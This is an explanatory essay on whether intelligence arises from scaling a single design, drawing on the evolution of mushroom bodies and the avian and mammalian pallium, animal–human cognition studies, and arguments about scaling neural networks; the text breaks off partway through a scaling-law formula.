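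The worm's mushroom bodies also contain sensory cells, which insect mushroom bodies and the vertebrate cortex do not. *Whole-body integration of gene expression and single-cell morphology* found these cells in a study of gene activity, and *Whole-body connectome of a segmented annelid larva* traced their connections in a three-day-old larva. The cells could be left over from an early stage of evolution, when the cells that detected smells sat next to the cells that learned about them. It is equally possible that the worm's structure is a different organ from the insect mushroom body and only shares its name.

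The main difficulty is that many annelids have no mushroom bodies. *Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida* found none in earthworms, medicinal leeches, lugworms or fan worms, and its title gives one explanation, that several groups lost them. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution* argues instead that mushroom bodies appeared later, within the annelids. Its evidence is that one early-branching group of annelids and another very large group both lack comparable structures. It calls claims of common origin based on two distantly related groups "at the best case highly tentative".

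If the common ancestor had mushroom bodies, every group without them must have lost them or descended from a group that did. If it had none, they must have evolved at least twice, once in annelids and once on the way to insects. Two gains look simpler than many losses, unless losing a brain structure is much easier than evolving one. Loss is probably easier, particularly for animals that burrow or stay in one place, but nobody knows by how much.

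Like the central complex, mushroom bodies have been matched to more than one part of the vertebrate brain. *Circadian Clock Dysfunction and Psychiatric Disease* cites an argument by Sarah Farris that they correspond to the cerebellum, not the pallium. Both mushroom bodies and the cerebellum send signals from a great many small cells to far fewer output cells. This wiring may turn up wherever a brain needs to tell similar inputs apart, because it does that well.

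Mushroom bodies almost certainly have a single origin within the insects, but their cell types have changed as well as their size. Popular Science's *What busy bees' brains can teach us about human evolution* describes a comparison between honeybees, which have three types of Kenyon cell, and the turnip sawfly, a more solitary relative with only one. All three bee types resembled the sawfly's to about the same extent, which suggests that a single multipurpose type split into specialists, rather than bees adding new types one at a time as the researchers had expected. A gene involved in long-term memory, for example, is active throughout the sawfly's Kenyon cells but mainly in one of the bee's three types.

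### Cortex, and birds that manage without it

The mammalian neocortex is the best-known candidate for a brain structure that could grow by repetition. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it repeats one basic circuit throughout, and that visual areas differ from auditory areas mainly in their connections with the rest of the brain. If he was right, evolution could enlarge a cortex by adding copies of the circuit. Critics object that cortical areas differ in their layers, cell types and density, and that nobody has found a function common to all the columns of cells he took to be the repeating units.

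The basic circuit of the neocortex has three steps. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses. A second group combines these signals, and a third sends the result out of the cortex. Birds have no layered neocortex, but their pallium contains the same three-step chain, with each group of neurons in a separate cluster or column. The chain appears twice, in the *dorsal ventricular ridge* and in the *hyperpallium* above it. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues showed that nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls also cross at right angles, in a pattern resembling that of the cortex.

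The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Neuroscientists who compare the wiring of the two groups' brains think this ancestor already had the three-step circuit. Those who compare embryos conclude that the circuits evolved separately, because the bird's ridge grows from the lower (ventral) part of the embryonic pallium and the neocortex grows from the upper (dorsal) part. Two papers published together in *Science* in February 2025 tested these views.

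For *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues worked out the order in which the neurons of each sensory circuit form. They injected chick and gecko embryos at early, middle and late stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, and later checked where the marked neurons had settled. They compared the results with what is known about mice.

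| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | Neurons that form first |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Upper | Output |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Upper | Output |
| Chick hyperpallium | Upper | No fixed order |
| Gecko ventricular ridge | Lower | Input |
| Chick ventricular ridge | Lower | Input |

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits of birds and mammals evolved separately and became alike. This is convincing for the ridge and the neocortex, which differ in both their origin and the order in which their neurons form. The case is weaker for the upper pallium, because the gecko's dorsal cortex forms in the same order as the mouse's, even though geckos are more closely related to birds. One simple explanation is that the common ancestor had an upper circuit that formed output neurons first, and that birds later lost this order. This is only a possibility, because the gecko results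 come from eight embryos, too few for the researchers to do any statistics.

The order in which neurons form may also be an unreliable guide to ancestry. In the chick's ridge, the input neurons of the visual circuit form early, while most neurons of the hearing circuit form late. If timing varies this much within one structure of one species, it could also have changed over 320 million years in a circuit that both lineages inherited.

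The researchers also compared which genes were active in early-forming neurons, using about 3,000 cells from each species. They sorted the combined cells into groups by gene activity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which carry signals along the three-step chain, each came mainly from a single species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons did. So birds and mammals seem to have kept the same inhibitory cells and developed different excitatory ones.

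The other paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), found the same contrast in a survey of the chicken's pallium. It also found inherited excitatory cells in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Neurons in the bird's mesopallium, part of the ridge, resembled some in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The paper's 2024 preprint called this resemblance a "previously unknown homology", but the published abstract says only that the cells' gene activity is "akin" to that of the mammalian neurons.

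According to the preprint, the ridge's input neurons look less like the neocortex's input neurons than like cells in the piriform cortex, which processes smell in mammals. If the ridge and the neocortex shared an ancestral circuit, we would expect their input neurons to resemble each other. Birds may have adapted an old smell circuit to handle sight and touch.

The strongest challenge to inferring ancestry from gene activity comes from the bird brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, another part of the ridge, grow from different regions of the embryo, and neurons do not migrate between them. Their cells are mostly distinct in the embryo, but in the adult, the researchers found few or no differences in gene activity between some types of neuron in the two regions. Cells with separate origins can evidently develop almost the same gene activity, probably because they have similar functions.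 The same could have happened in mushroom bodies and the pallium, where the case for a common origin also relies on genes that are active in both.

The dispute is partly about what counts as inherited. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that a conserved circuit must develop in a conserved way, so by their definition circuits that develop differently are not homologous. Other biologists treat cells with matching gene activity as homologous wherever they form. The two papers are also not fully independent, because Fernando García-Moreno helped supervise both. He says in the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* that a shared evolutionary history still connects us to other species. That description fits the inhibitory neurons and the hippocampus better than the sensory circuits.

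### What follows from each history

An old, inherited design is not necessarily the best one available. A structure may persist only because so many other parts of the animal depend on it that almost any change to it does harm. The basal ganglia could have lasted more than 500 million years because they work well, because they are hard to replace, or both.

If birds and mammals evolved their three-step sensory circuits separately, such circuits cannot be extraordinarily hard to evolve. Nor do the neurons need to lie in six layers, as they do in most of the neocortex; crows are intelligent with neurons arranged in clusters. But birds and mammals both inherited a pallium, a thalamus, basal ganglia and a set of inhibitory neurons, so their example shows at most that the circuit is easy to evolve from those parts. It therefore gives only limited support to the idea that intelligence is a likely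 product of evolution.

It also matters how many lineages had the same starting point but never became nearly as intelligent as a crow or a monkey. Two successes among three lineages would suggest that the step is easy, while two among three hundred would suggest luck or unusual circumstances. Nobody can yet do this count, partly because biologists disagree about what would qualify as a success.

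Whether a design evolved once or several times does not show whether it improves when enlarged. Insects inherited their breathing system, a network of air tubes, from a common ancestor. It serves millions of species but works poorly in a large body. Flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, yet no living flier weighs as much as a sheep. A learning circuit could likewise be ancient, or have evolved many times, and still stop improving beyond a certain size.

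To test for scaling, researchers would have to give the same transfer tests to closely related species that have the same cell types and wiring but different numbers of neurons. Ravens and magpies would be suitable if their cell types and wiring match. Researchers would need to check the anatomy first because a larger repertoire of behaviour can come with new cell types, as with the bee and the sawfly.

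## Can more capacity alone explain human reasoning and language?

The human brain has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, yet no other primate speaks a language or does algebra. Cantlon and Piantadosi argued in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that an increase in information capacity, meaning how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time, is enough to explain this difference. They think humans inherited more of this capacity than other primates, and that everything else distinctive about human thinking follows from it.

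Proponents of the capacity explanation argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability, such as grammar or understanding other people's beliefs. A gift for grammar would not obviously help anyone make a spear, and it would not explain why people beat other primates at simple tasks that don't involve grammar, such as remembering pictures.

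The theory makes three predictions. Other species should partly succeed at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human ability. Species should differ measurably on basic tests of learning and memory. And a small gain in capacity should sometimes produce a new ability.

Partial successes are easy to find, including for *recursion*, which means putting a structure inside another of the same type, as in "Mary thinks that it is raining". In one experiment, American adults, Amazonian adults, children and macaques learned sequences of symbols that fitted either a nested pattern or a plain order. People of all ages and both cultures tended to nest new combinations. The macaques did so only after extra training, and crows later did at least as well as the macaques. Children with more working memory (the ability to hold things in mind briefly) nested more often. But partial success is also consistent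 with rival theories, because an animal can often pass a test by a simpler method than a person would use, so this prediction is less informative than the other two.

### Memory in pigeons, monkeys and people

Pigeons, monkeys and people can all view a list of pictures and then tell whether a test picture was in it. All three remember the first and last pictures best. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the pigeon's memory fades about three times faster than the monkey's, and the monkey's about three times faster than the human's.

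Suppose a memory loses half its strength in 90 seconds in a human, 30 seconds in a monkey and 10 seconds in a pigeon. After 30 seconds, the human would have 79 per cent of the memory left, the monkey 50 per cent and the pigeon about 13 per cent. These half-lives are invented, but a difference like this would be one of degree.

People also remember more. They can learn over 2,500 pictures in a five-hour experiment. In a task that Cantlon and Piantadosi call comparable, pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000 pictures, and baboons needed three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. When touching a series of positions in the order they appeared, baboons do reliably better than chance with three or four positions, and people with up to six. Chimpanzees come closer to human performance. After a year of practice at touching briefly flashed numerals in order, they were generally within the human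 range with five numerals, but with six they scored 65 per cent and people scored 80.

One of the most striking comparisons between people and macaques is weaker than it looks, because the people were told the rule in advance. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that people took 30 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy in telling sequences of tones apart, and macaques took 400. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) reports that the macaques in this experiment reached only 70 per cent after 400 trials with each sequence, which makes the gap larger. But it also reports that the experimenters had told the people to press a button when the tones fell in pitch. The macaques had practised a similar task, which is not the same as knowing the rule.

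For a fairer comparison, Ghirlanda and colleagues repeated an old pigeon experiment with people. Without being told the rule, participants had to respond to one colour followed by another, but not to the reverse order or to either colour twice. The people passed 95 per cent within 25 trials per sequence, while the pigeons had taken 1,000 to reach 85 per cent.

People do learn and remember better than other animals on simple tasks, often by a wide margin. It is less clear that a single quantity explains all these differences. Memory fades three times more slowly in people than in monkeys, but people can copy a series only about one and a half times as long as a baboon can, and children aged three to five learned an oddity rule in about a tenth of the trials that chimpanzees needed. The theory gives no way to predict the ratio for a given task. Cantlon and Piantadosi also list elephants among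 the animals with the most self-control, but in the 36-species comparison they cite, elephants took only one task and had the lowest score on it.

### A rule shorter than the data

The third prediction needs an explanation of how more capacity could produce a new kind of ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi give one with a computer simulation. The simulated learner receives a string of letters, such as ABBABBABB, and looks for a way to produce it by combining a small set of operations, including joining two things into a pair, repeating something and reversing it. For this string, it could pair B with B, pair A with the result, and repeat the whole thing three times.

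The learner then checks whether the recipe is shorter than the string. If it is, the learner has found a pattern, which it can use to continue the string. If no recipe is shorter, it might as well memorise the letters. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible string with its shortest recipe and found that short strings generally have no recipe shorter than themselves. Even a clever learner can therefore discover very little structure if it can hold fewer than four or five items.

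The comparison is easy to do by hand if each letter, the instruction "repeat" and the number of repeats each take one unit of storage. The rule "repeat AB" then takes four units, however many times AB repeats.

| Letters the learner can hold | What it sees | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AB | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | ABAB | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | ABABAB | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | ABABABAB | 8 | 4 |

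If the learner has room for only four letters, storing the rule saves no memory. With room for six, the rule takes less memory than the letters, and the learner can generalise instead of only repeating what it heard. It can predict the seventh letter, the eighth and the hundredth. If it also stores the rule with blanks in place of A and B, it can apply the rule to CDCDCD at once.

More generally, memorising a group of $k$ letters repeated $n$ times costs $kn$, and the rule costs $k + 2$. The rule is cheaper when

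$$k(n-1) > 2$$

A single repeated letter passes this test at four items (AAAA) and a repeated pair at six. These thresholds depend on the weights given to the operations. If "repeat" and its number together weigh 4 instead of 2, the pair needs eight items. "Four or five" comes from the particular set of operations in the simulation, so we should not expect to find exactly that boundary in an animal.

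A learner can also compensate for a small memory by learning over many trials. Once it has learned that B follows A and A follows B, it can continue the sequence ABAB indefinitely while remembering only the last letter. These associations do not help it continue CDCD, so the limit on transfer remains. But honeybees that saw one sample at a time transferred a matching rule to new stimuli, so at least some abstract rules do not require an animal to hold four things in mind at once.

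The more serious problem is that the simulated learner has all its operations, including recursion, from the start. The simulation shows that too little memory can hide an ability a learner already has, but not that animals have those operations, which is the point in dispute with the other theories. If an animal had no way to represent "repeat", more memory would only let it memorise longer strings.

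Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem about computers. A computer whose memory grows extremely slowly with the length of its input can recognise only patterns that a fixed number of memory states can check. It can recognise repeated ABs, as in ABABAB, but not a run of As followed by equally many Bs, because that requires counting the As, however many there are. With somewhat more memory it can do both, so a gradual increase in memory can produce a sudden change in the kinds of pattern a computer can recognise. But the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, and every brain has limited capacity. People get lost even in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of nesting. The theorem shows that this kind of jump is possible, but not that one separates apes from humans.

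### Relations between relations

Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though neither the animals nor their homes look alike. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that no other animal can understand such analogies. In their view, other animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one thing looking like another, but only humans reinterpret those relations in terms of the roles things play, so that the nest and the doghouse both count as homes.

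Penn and colleagues expect other animals to fall short in language, causal reasoning and reasoning about beliefs for the same reason, which is that they don't represent relations the way humans do. A sentence has a subject whatever word fills that position. Gravity, which nobody can see, plays the same part in the fall of an apple and of a cup. Other people's beliefs can't be seen either. Penn and colleagues doubt that language or culture could have closed the gap without a change in how the mind represents relations.

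The standard test is relational matching-to-sample. An animal that sees the pair AA should choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF should choose GH over JJ. Neither choice shares an item with the sample, so the animal can only use the relation between the items, same or different, to choose correctly. By 2008, chimpanzees with some experience of symbolic tokens had passed, as had three orangutans and a gorilla without that training. Baboons and pigeons had passed with displays that contained more items.

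Penn and colleagues reply that the test cannot show, even in principle, that an animal compares one relation with another. An animal can pass by judging how varied the sample looks and then picking the option that looks about as varied.

Their best evidence is an experiment that Joël Fagot and colleagues published in 2001 with two baboons and two people. Each display had 16 icons, either all alike or all different. Both species learned to match displays of the same kind and applied the rule to new icons. Cutting the sample to two icons hardly affected the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they differed. On the entropy measure used for the pigeon displays, the cut reduces the score for different icons from 4 to 1, while the score for identical icons stays at 0. If the baboons were judging variety, they should therefore have struggled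 only with the "different" samples, which is what happened. Two baboons are a small sample, but their pattern of errors is hard to explain if they had grasped difference as people do.

Edward Wasserman, whose own work had shown how strongly pigeons rely on variety, thought this conclusion premature. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), he pointed out that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals given those experiences might get further. In 2015 he, Anna Smirnova and two colleagues reported that crows could do relational matching. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the crows handled relations of shape, colour and size, though apes learn the same task more readily and do about as well as a three-year-old child.

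The crows' success is evidence against any claim that relational matching needs a primate brain or language. But the crows may still have relied on the amount of variety, because a crow with a low enough threshold could tell a pair that scores 1 from a pair that scores 0. A better test would use three items. AAB and ABB each contain two of one thing and one of another, so both score 0.92. An animal that saw AAB and chose CCD over EFF would have to notice how the items were arranged, since both options have the same amount of variety.

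Cantlon and Piantadosi think relational reasoning is difficult because of the number of things to keep track of. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" involves four, and adults who are also remembering something else start matching objects instead of relations. Children under about four usually fail unless someone gives them a word for the relation, and symbols for "same" and "different" also help chimpanzees. This is good evidence that relational reasoning needs capacity, but Penn and colleagues could accept that, since a special process could also need plenty of memory.

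The theory depends on children crossing a threshold, so it also needs to settle when they cross it, which is still uncertain. Cantlon and Piantadosi place the change between the ages of three and five, when they think children become able to handle rules across four items. But they also cite a scheme in which children manage relations among four things only at about 11.

### Remembering what came first

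Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist propose that humans differ from other animals in what they store before they start to reason. In their account, other animals cannot faithfully remember the order of arbitrary events. Order matters because "killer whale" and "whale killer" mean different things, and a recipe is useless with its steps shuffled. If they are right, this limit alone would rule out language, planning and complicated imitation.

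A review of 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals found that the animals had surprising trouble with simple-looking sequences. Pigeons learned to tell the sequence BAB from AAA with 95 per cent accuracy in about 300 trials, but hardly improved in about 2,000 trials at telling BAB from AAB. They could see the stimuli and do the task, so something about BAB and AAB made them hard to tell apart.

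Ghirlanda and colleagues explain this with memory traces. Each stimulus leaves a trace of strength $m$, which rises towards 1 while the stimulus is present and fades towards 0 when it has gone:

$$m' = r_{\text{up}}(1-m) \ \text{(present)}, \qquad m' = -r_{\text{down}}\,m \ \text{(absent)}$$

Here $m'$ is the rate at which the trace changes, and $r_{\text{up}}$ and $r_{\text{down}}$ set how quickly it grows and fades. The animal stores only the strength of each trace, with no record of which stimulus came first. Two sequences are hard to tell apart if they leave similar traces.

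Suppose each time a stimulus appears, its trace rises by 80 per cent of the gap between its current value and 1, and the trace halves while the other stimulus is showing. After AB, the trace of A has risen to 0.8 and then fallen to 0.4, while the trace of B is 0.8. The last column of the table treats each pair of traces as a point on a graph and gives its distance from the point for AB.

| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
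|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

So an animal trained to respond to AB should confuse it most with BB and least with AA. Dogs and pigeons make errors in this order. The model also fits results from zebra finches that had learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to other sequences of three. When they heard four sounds, they treated BABA like ABA and BBAA like BAA, as expected if their memory of the first sound had faded or been overwritten. Across 68 data sets, the predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Ghirlanda and colleagues fitted the rates separately for each experiment, which would improve any model's fit, but the direction of the animals' errors still supports this one.

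The review had no experiments on apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, tested four bonobos. The bonobos had to press one button when a screen turned blue and then yellow, and another after any of the other three sequences of those colours. After at least 2,300 trials each, they had not learned the difference. Five students learned it almost at once without being told the rule. A further test of whether the bonobos were relying on traces was inconclusive. Stockholm University's *The sense of order distinguishes humans from other animals* (2023) presents memory for order as a fundamental building block of human culture.

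Most of the animal results that seem to contradict the hypothesis have another explanation. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys saw five pictures in sequence, then had to pick the earlier of two. They could have done this by choosing the picture with the fainter memory trace. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* describes monkeys and pigeons learning to touch five items in a fixed order, but all five are on the screen together. Lind and colleagues exclude such tasks because each response can serve as the cue for the next. Songbirds do remember the order of sounds in their songs, perhaps with a specialised memory that works only for song.

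A bonobo's understanding of English is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a bonobo that responded correctly to both "Put some water in the coke" and "Put some coke in the water". They also credit a bonobo called Kanzi with understanding sentences, yet Kanzi was one of the four that could not learn the order of two colours. Traces might be enough to separate the two requests, since the trace of the last word would be fresher, but they should then also have been enough to learn the order of blue and yellow. Perhaps years of hearing speech taught the bonobos to attend to the order of words but not of other things.

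Cantlon and Piantadosi count the same sequence data as support for their own theory, since holding more items for longer should make sequences easier. In the trace model, that is only partly true. If traces in the example above lost 10 per cent of their strength instead of half, AB would leave traces of 0.72 and 0.80, and BA would leave 0.80 and 0.72. The distance between the two pairs would shrink from 0.57 to 0.11. This kind of longer-lasting memory would make it harder to tell which stimulus came first, because both traces would still be close to full strength. To keep the order, a brain would need to read the traces more precisely, which would be a difference of degree, or store something else, such as a label for first and second, which would be a difference of kind.

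Language could supply such labels. A student who silently says "blue, then yellow" can remember the order as a short phrase. Ghirlanda and colleagues doubt that language is the whole explanation, because learning a language itself requires a memory for order, but they accept that each might strengthen the other during childhood. Testing children before they can talk would help show whether they can remember order without language.

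### Shapes as programs

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed in 2022 that humans think with mental symbols, which they combine into something like small computer programs. Geometry is one of their examples. A person could represent a square as "draw a side, turn 90 degrees, do this four times". An irregular four-sided figure has no such shortcut, so a person would have to store up to four lengths and four angles. If people think this way, they should find regular shapes easier than irregular ones. An animal that only compares how shapes look would have less reason to find squares easier.

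In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, including Dehaene, compared how sensitive people and baboons are to regular shapes. The people were more sensitive, and the paper's title calls this "a putative signature of human singularity". But the difference could have other causes, such as people growing up among drawings and buildings.

Dehaene's theory is closer to Cantlon and Piantadosi's than either is to the other rivals. Both hold that people search for short programs. A short program can generate a square, just as "repeat AB" can generate a long sequence. The theories differ on whether other primates have the mental language to write such programs. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that nobody knows which kinds of procedure other species can learn, or whether memory limits them. An animal that treated regular shapes as special would be evidence against Dehaene's theory, provided the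 experimenters could show that it wasn't responding to something simpler, such as symmetry.

### What culture adds

People learn much of what looks like human intelligence from others, including algebra, which no individual invented. A fair comparison with a chimpanzee would have to exclude everything learned this way. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy have suggested that a child who somehow grew up alone on a desert island would not think very differently from other great apes.

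In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) review evidence that children who have to make a tool on their own do no better than other animals that use tools flexibly until they are about eight or nine. One such task is bending a wire into a hook, which a crow has also done. But two-year-olds quickly learn to use tools by watching others. Children even copy pointless steps that chimpanzees leave out, such as tapping a box before raking out the reward. People depend on tools and recipes whose workings are hidden, so copying every step makes sense when a learner cannot tell which ones matter.

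Accurate copying can turn a small advantage into a huge one. Suppose each generation of a community learns a share $p$ of the skills its parents had and invents $a$ new ones. The number of skills settles at

$$K = \frac{a}{1-p}$$

With two inventions per generation, a community ends up with 20 skills if $p = 0.9$ and 200 if $p = 0.99$. The second community copies only 10% better and is no more inventive, but a visitor comparing the two might well conclude that its members had a different kind of mind. The numbers are made up, and the formula leaves out a lot, including the way one skill can make another easier to learn.

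Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because apes raised among people do not develop human-level abilities. In one project, a child and a bonobo both began learning to use a keyboard of symbols at three months old. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced but had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". So some inherited difference must let children make use of what a culture offers.

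That difference might be quite small. Tomasello emphasises motives and attention, such as the readiness to share a goal with someone else. Cantlon and Piantadosi think learning speed matters more, because a watcher has to learn at the demonstrator's pace. In a puzzle-box experiment they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned the first one or two stages by watching, but only children aged three or four learned the third. This is consistent with a limit on capacity, although the children may also have been keener to copy. A memory for order would help with the same task. Culture therefore reduces what the other theories have to explain more than it competes with them, since whatever humans inherited needed only to make copying good enough for skills to build up.

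Laland and Seed doubt that there was a single change. They find no trait unique to humans that could explain the difference between humans and other animals on its own. In their account, humans are good at many things, and these abilities strengthen one another. For example, people who can talk can plan together. Cantlon and Piantadosi would object that a separate improvement in every area is convenient to propose after the fact, and that one general improvement would have the same effect.

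### Telling degree from kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi want to keep Darwin's view and still explain why humans seem so different. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says that differences in degree between humans and other primates "lead to differences in the kind". A person who has learned to find nested patterns has a process that a monkey lacks, and so differs from it in kind, even if the person inherited only a larger memory. Penn and colleagues describe the discontinuity they propose as one in the "degree" to which animals approximate a system of symbols. The two sides could agree about the adult human and still disagree about what evolution changed.

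To make progress, researchers would first have to measure capacity separately from the abilities it should explain. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because an animal's failure is the only evidence for the lack of capacity that is supposed to explain it. Macphail's critics made the same objection to his contextual variables. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest some measures, such as how well an animal predicts the next item in a patterned sequence. They concede that capacity is hard to measure directly, partly because people compress what they remember by putting it into words.

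With such a measure, experimenters could match the species for capacity before comparing them. Chimpanzees that remember five numerals as well as some people do could take the AAB and ABB test alongside those people. If the numerals measure the right thing, the capacity theory predicts similar scores, whereas Penn and colleagues predict that the chimpanzees would still fail. Experimenters could also lower human capacity by giving adults a second task while preventing them from naming the items. The kinds of errors these adults made would be more informative than their scores. If they confused AB with BB more than with AA, as dogs and pigeons do, they would probably have the same trace memory as those animals. If they became equally worse at everything, they would seem to be storing order in some other way.

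The theories also disagree about other animals. If capacity grows with neuron number, monkeys should learn sequences faster than pigeons. Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant difference in learning speed between the non-human species in their review, and Lind and colleagues say the same of hundreds of experiments on remembering a single item. These findings favour a single gap between humans and other animals over a gradual increase in ability across species. But monkeys remembered lists of pictures for three times as long as pigeons did. The reviews also combine experiments with different stimuli and delays, which could obscure real differences between species. An experiment that gave pigeons, monkeys, apes and young children the same sequences would be more useful than another review.

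Even a clear gap between humans and apes would be hard to interpret because, as Suddendorf (2008) points out, all our closest relatives have died out. If only the shortest and tallest people in a town had survived, a newcomer might think they belonged to two different populations. The minds of early humans and Neanderthals may have filled the space between a chimpanzee's and ours, but researchers can't test them. Children are the nearest substitute, because researchers can follow the same child as its memory grows. If each child began to solve relational problems soon after its memory reached a certain size, whatever its age and vocabulary, the case for capacity would be much stronger. If children with equal memories performed differently depending on the words they knew, language would explain more of their reasoning.

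## Do artificial neural networks show that one design can be scaled up?

Artificial neural networks offer a more direct test of the effect of size than animals do, because engineers can make a network a thousand times larger and keep its design. Biologists cannot give a pigeon a thousand times as many neurons and see whether it learns the same/different rule from fewer pictures. The guppy breeders achieved a difference of only 12 per cent.

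These networks consist of simple units in layers, loosely modelled on neurons. As *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* explains, each unit computes

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are signals from the layer below, the weights $w_i$ play the part of synapse strengths, $b$ is a constant, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. To train the network, engineers show it an example, measure its error and nudge every weight in the direction that reduces the error. They then repeat this millions of times. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*, and their number is the usual measure of its size.

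### The argument from brains

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that powerful networks are just weak ones scaled up, much as "human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains". Branwen was responding to GPT-3, a language model (a network trained to predict text) that OpenAI had just announced. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in total.

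The argument for scaling starts with the human brain, which has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only several million years ago, which left little time for a new way of learning to evolve. So the human mind probably came from enlarging an existing design. If engineers have a design that also improves when enlarged, they may not need to understand intelligence to build it.

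In 2015, Jacob Cannell made the related argument that the brain is a general-purpose learning system, not a set of modules genetically programmed for particular tasks, according to *A Decade Later* (2025), a post by the company he founded. Part of his evidence was that when researchers rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the brain region that normally handles hearing, it developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles. Critics reply that this region supports poorer vision than ordinary visual cortex, so the regions are not fully interchangeable.

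Cannell counts training time as well as size. He estimates that a human brain is three times as large as a chimpanzee's and matures for twice as long, which gives it six times as much learning, or perhaps ten times when some smaller changes are included. He thinks language then mattered more than size or training time, because it let each person learn from earlier generations. He also thinks that several lineages, including whales, elephants, birds and octopuses, evolved similar learning systems separately, so his argument requires a design that scales but doesn't require all these animals to have inherited it.

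Branwen distinguishes this strong version of the scaling hypothesis from a weaker one, which he attributed to the AI company DeepMind in 2020. According to the weaker version, researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of the brain, but they can then enlarge each part, and no special ingredient separates people from chimpanzees or rodents.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning* (learning from rewards by trial and error), also thinks that humans and other animals share most of what matters for intelligence. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and he described language as "a small veneer on the surface". But Sutton does not think that enlarging language models is the way to build intelligence, because in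 his view they imitate what people have written, while a squirrel learns by acting and seeing what happens. A person can therefore believe in an old, shared design and still deny that today's networks have it.

### Two arguments from Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used brains to argue for large networks and later to argue that size was not enough. In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, he recounted an argument from ten years earlier (the blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* has a transcript). If a real neuron takes about a hundredth of a second to pass on a signal, then anything a person does in a tenth of a second takes at most about ten steps in a row. A network with ten layers should be able to do it too, provided that artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones. The argument shows at most that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show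 that training will find them, or how many examples training would need.

In the same talk Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass. According to *An observation on self-play*, most animals on the graph lie along one straight line, but the hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) follow a line with a steeper slope. Equal steps along each axis multiply the quantity by the same factor, so a slope of $k$ means that brain mass grows as body mass to the power $k$. With Jerison's exponent of 0.67, an animal eight times as heavy has a brain about four times as heavy. With a hypothetical exponent of 1.5, its brain would be about 23 times as heavy.

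Sutskever took the graph as an example of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". He thought that AI needed a different kind of scaling too, because developers were running out of text to train on. Branwen and Sutskever drew nearly opposite lessons from the growth of the human brain. The graph cannot show which of them is right, because it compares brain size with body size and does not measure how well any animal thinks. A lineage could move to a steeper line by adding more of the same neurons.

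All these arguments are weakest where they infer similar circuits from similar neuron counts. One experiment suggests that differences between species other than neuron count also matter. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues put human glial progenitor cells, which develop into the brain's supporting cells, into newborn mice. The mice grew up to learn several tasks faster than ordinary mice. The human cells may have made synapses easier to strengthen, which would change how the brain learns without adding neurons.

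### What a scaling law measures

In machine learning, a *scaling law* describes how a network's prediction error falls as its size, training data or training computation grows. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives a probability to every possible token, and if the token that comes next had probability $p$, the error is $-\ln p$. This is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1. The average error over a long text is called the *loss*.

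For GPT-3 and smaller models of the same family, Branwen uses the formula

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

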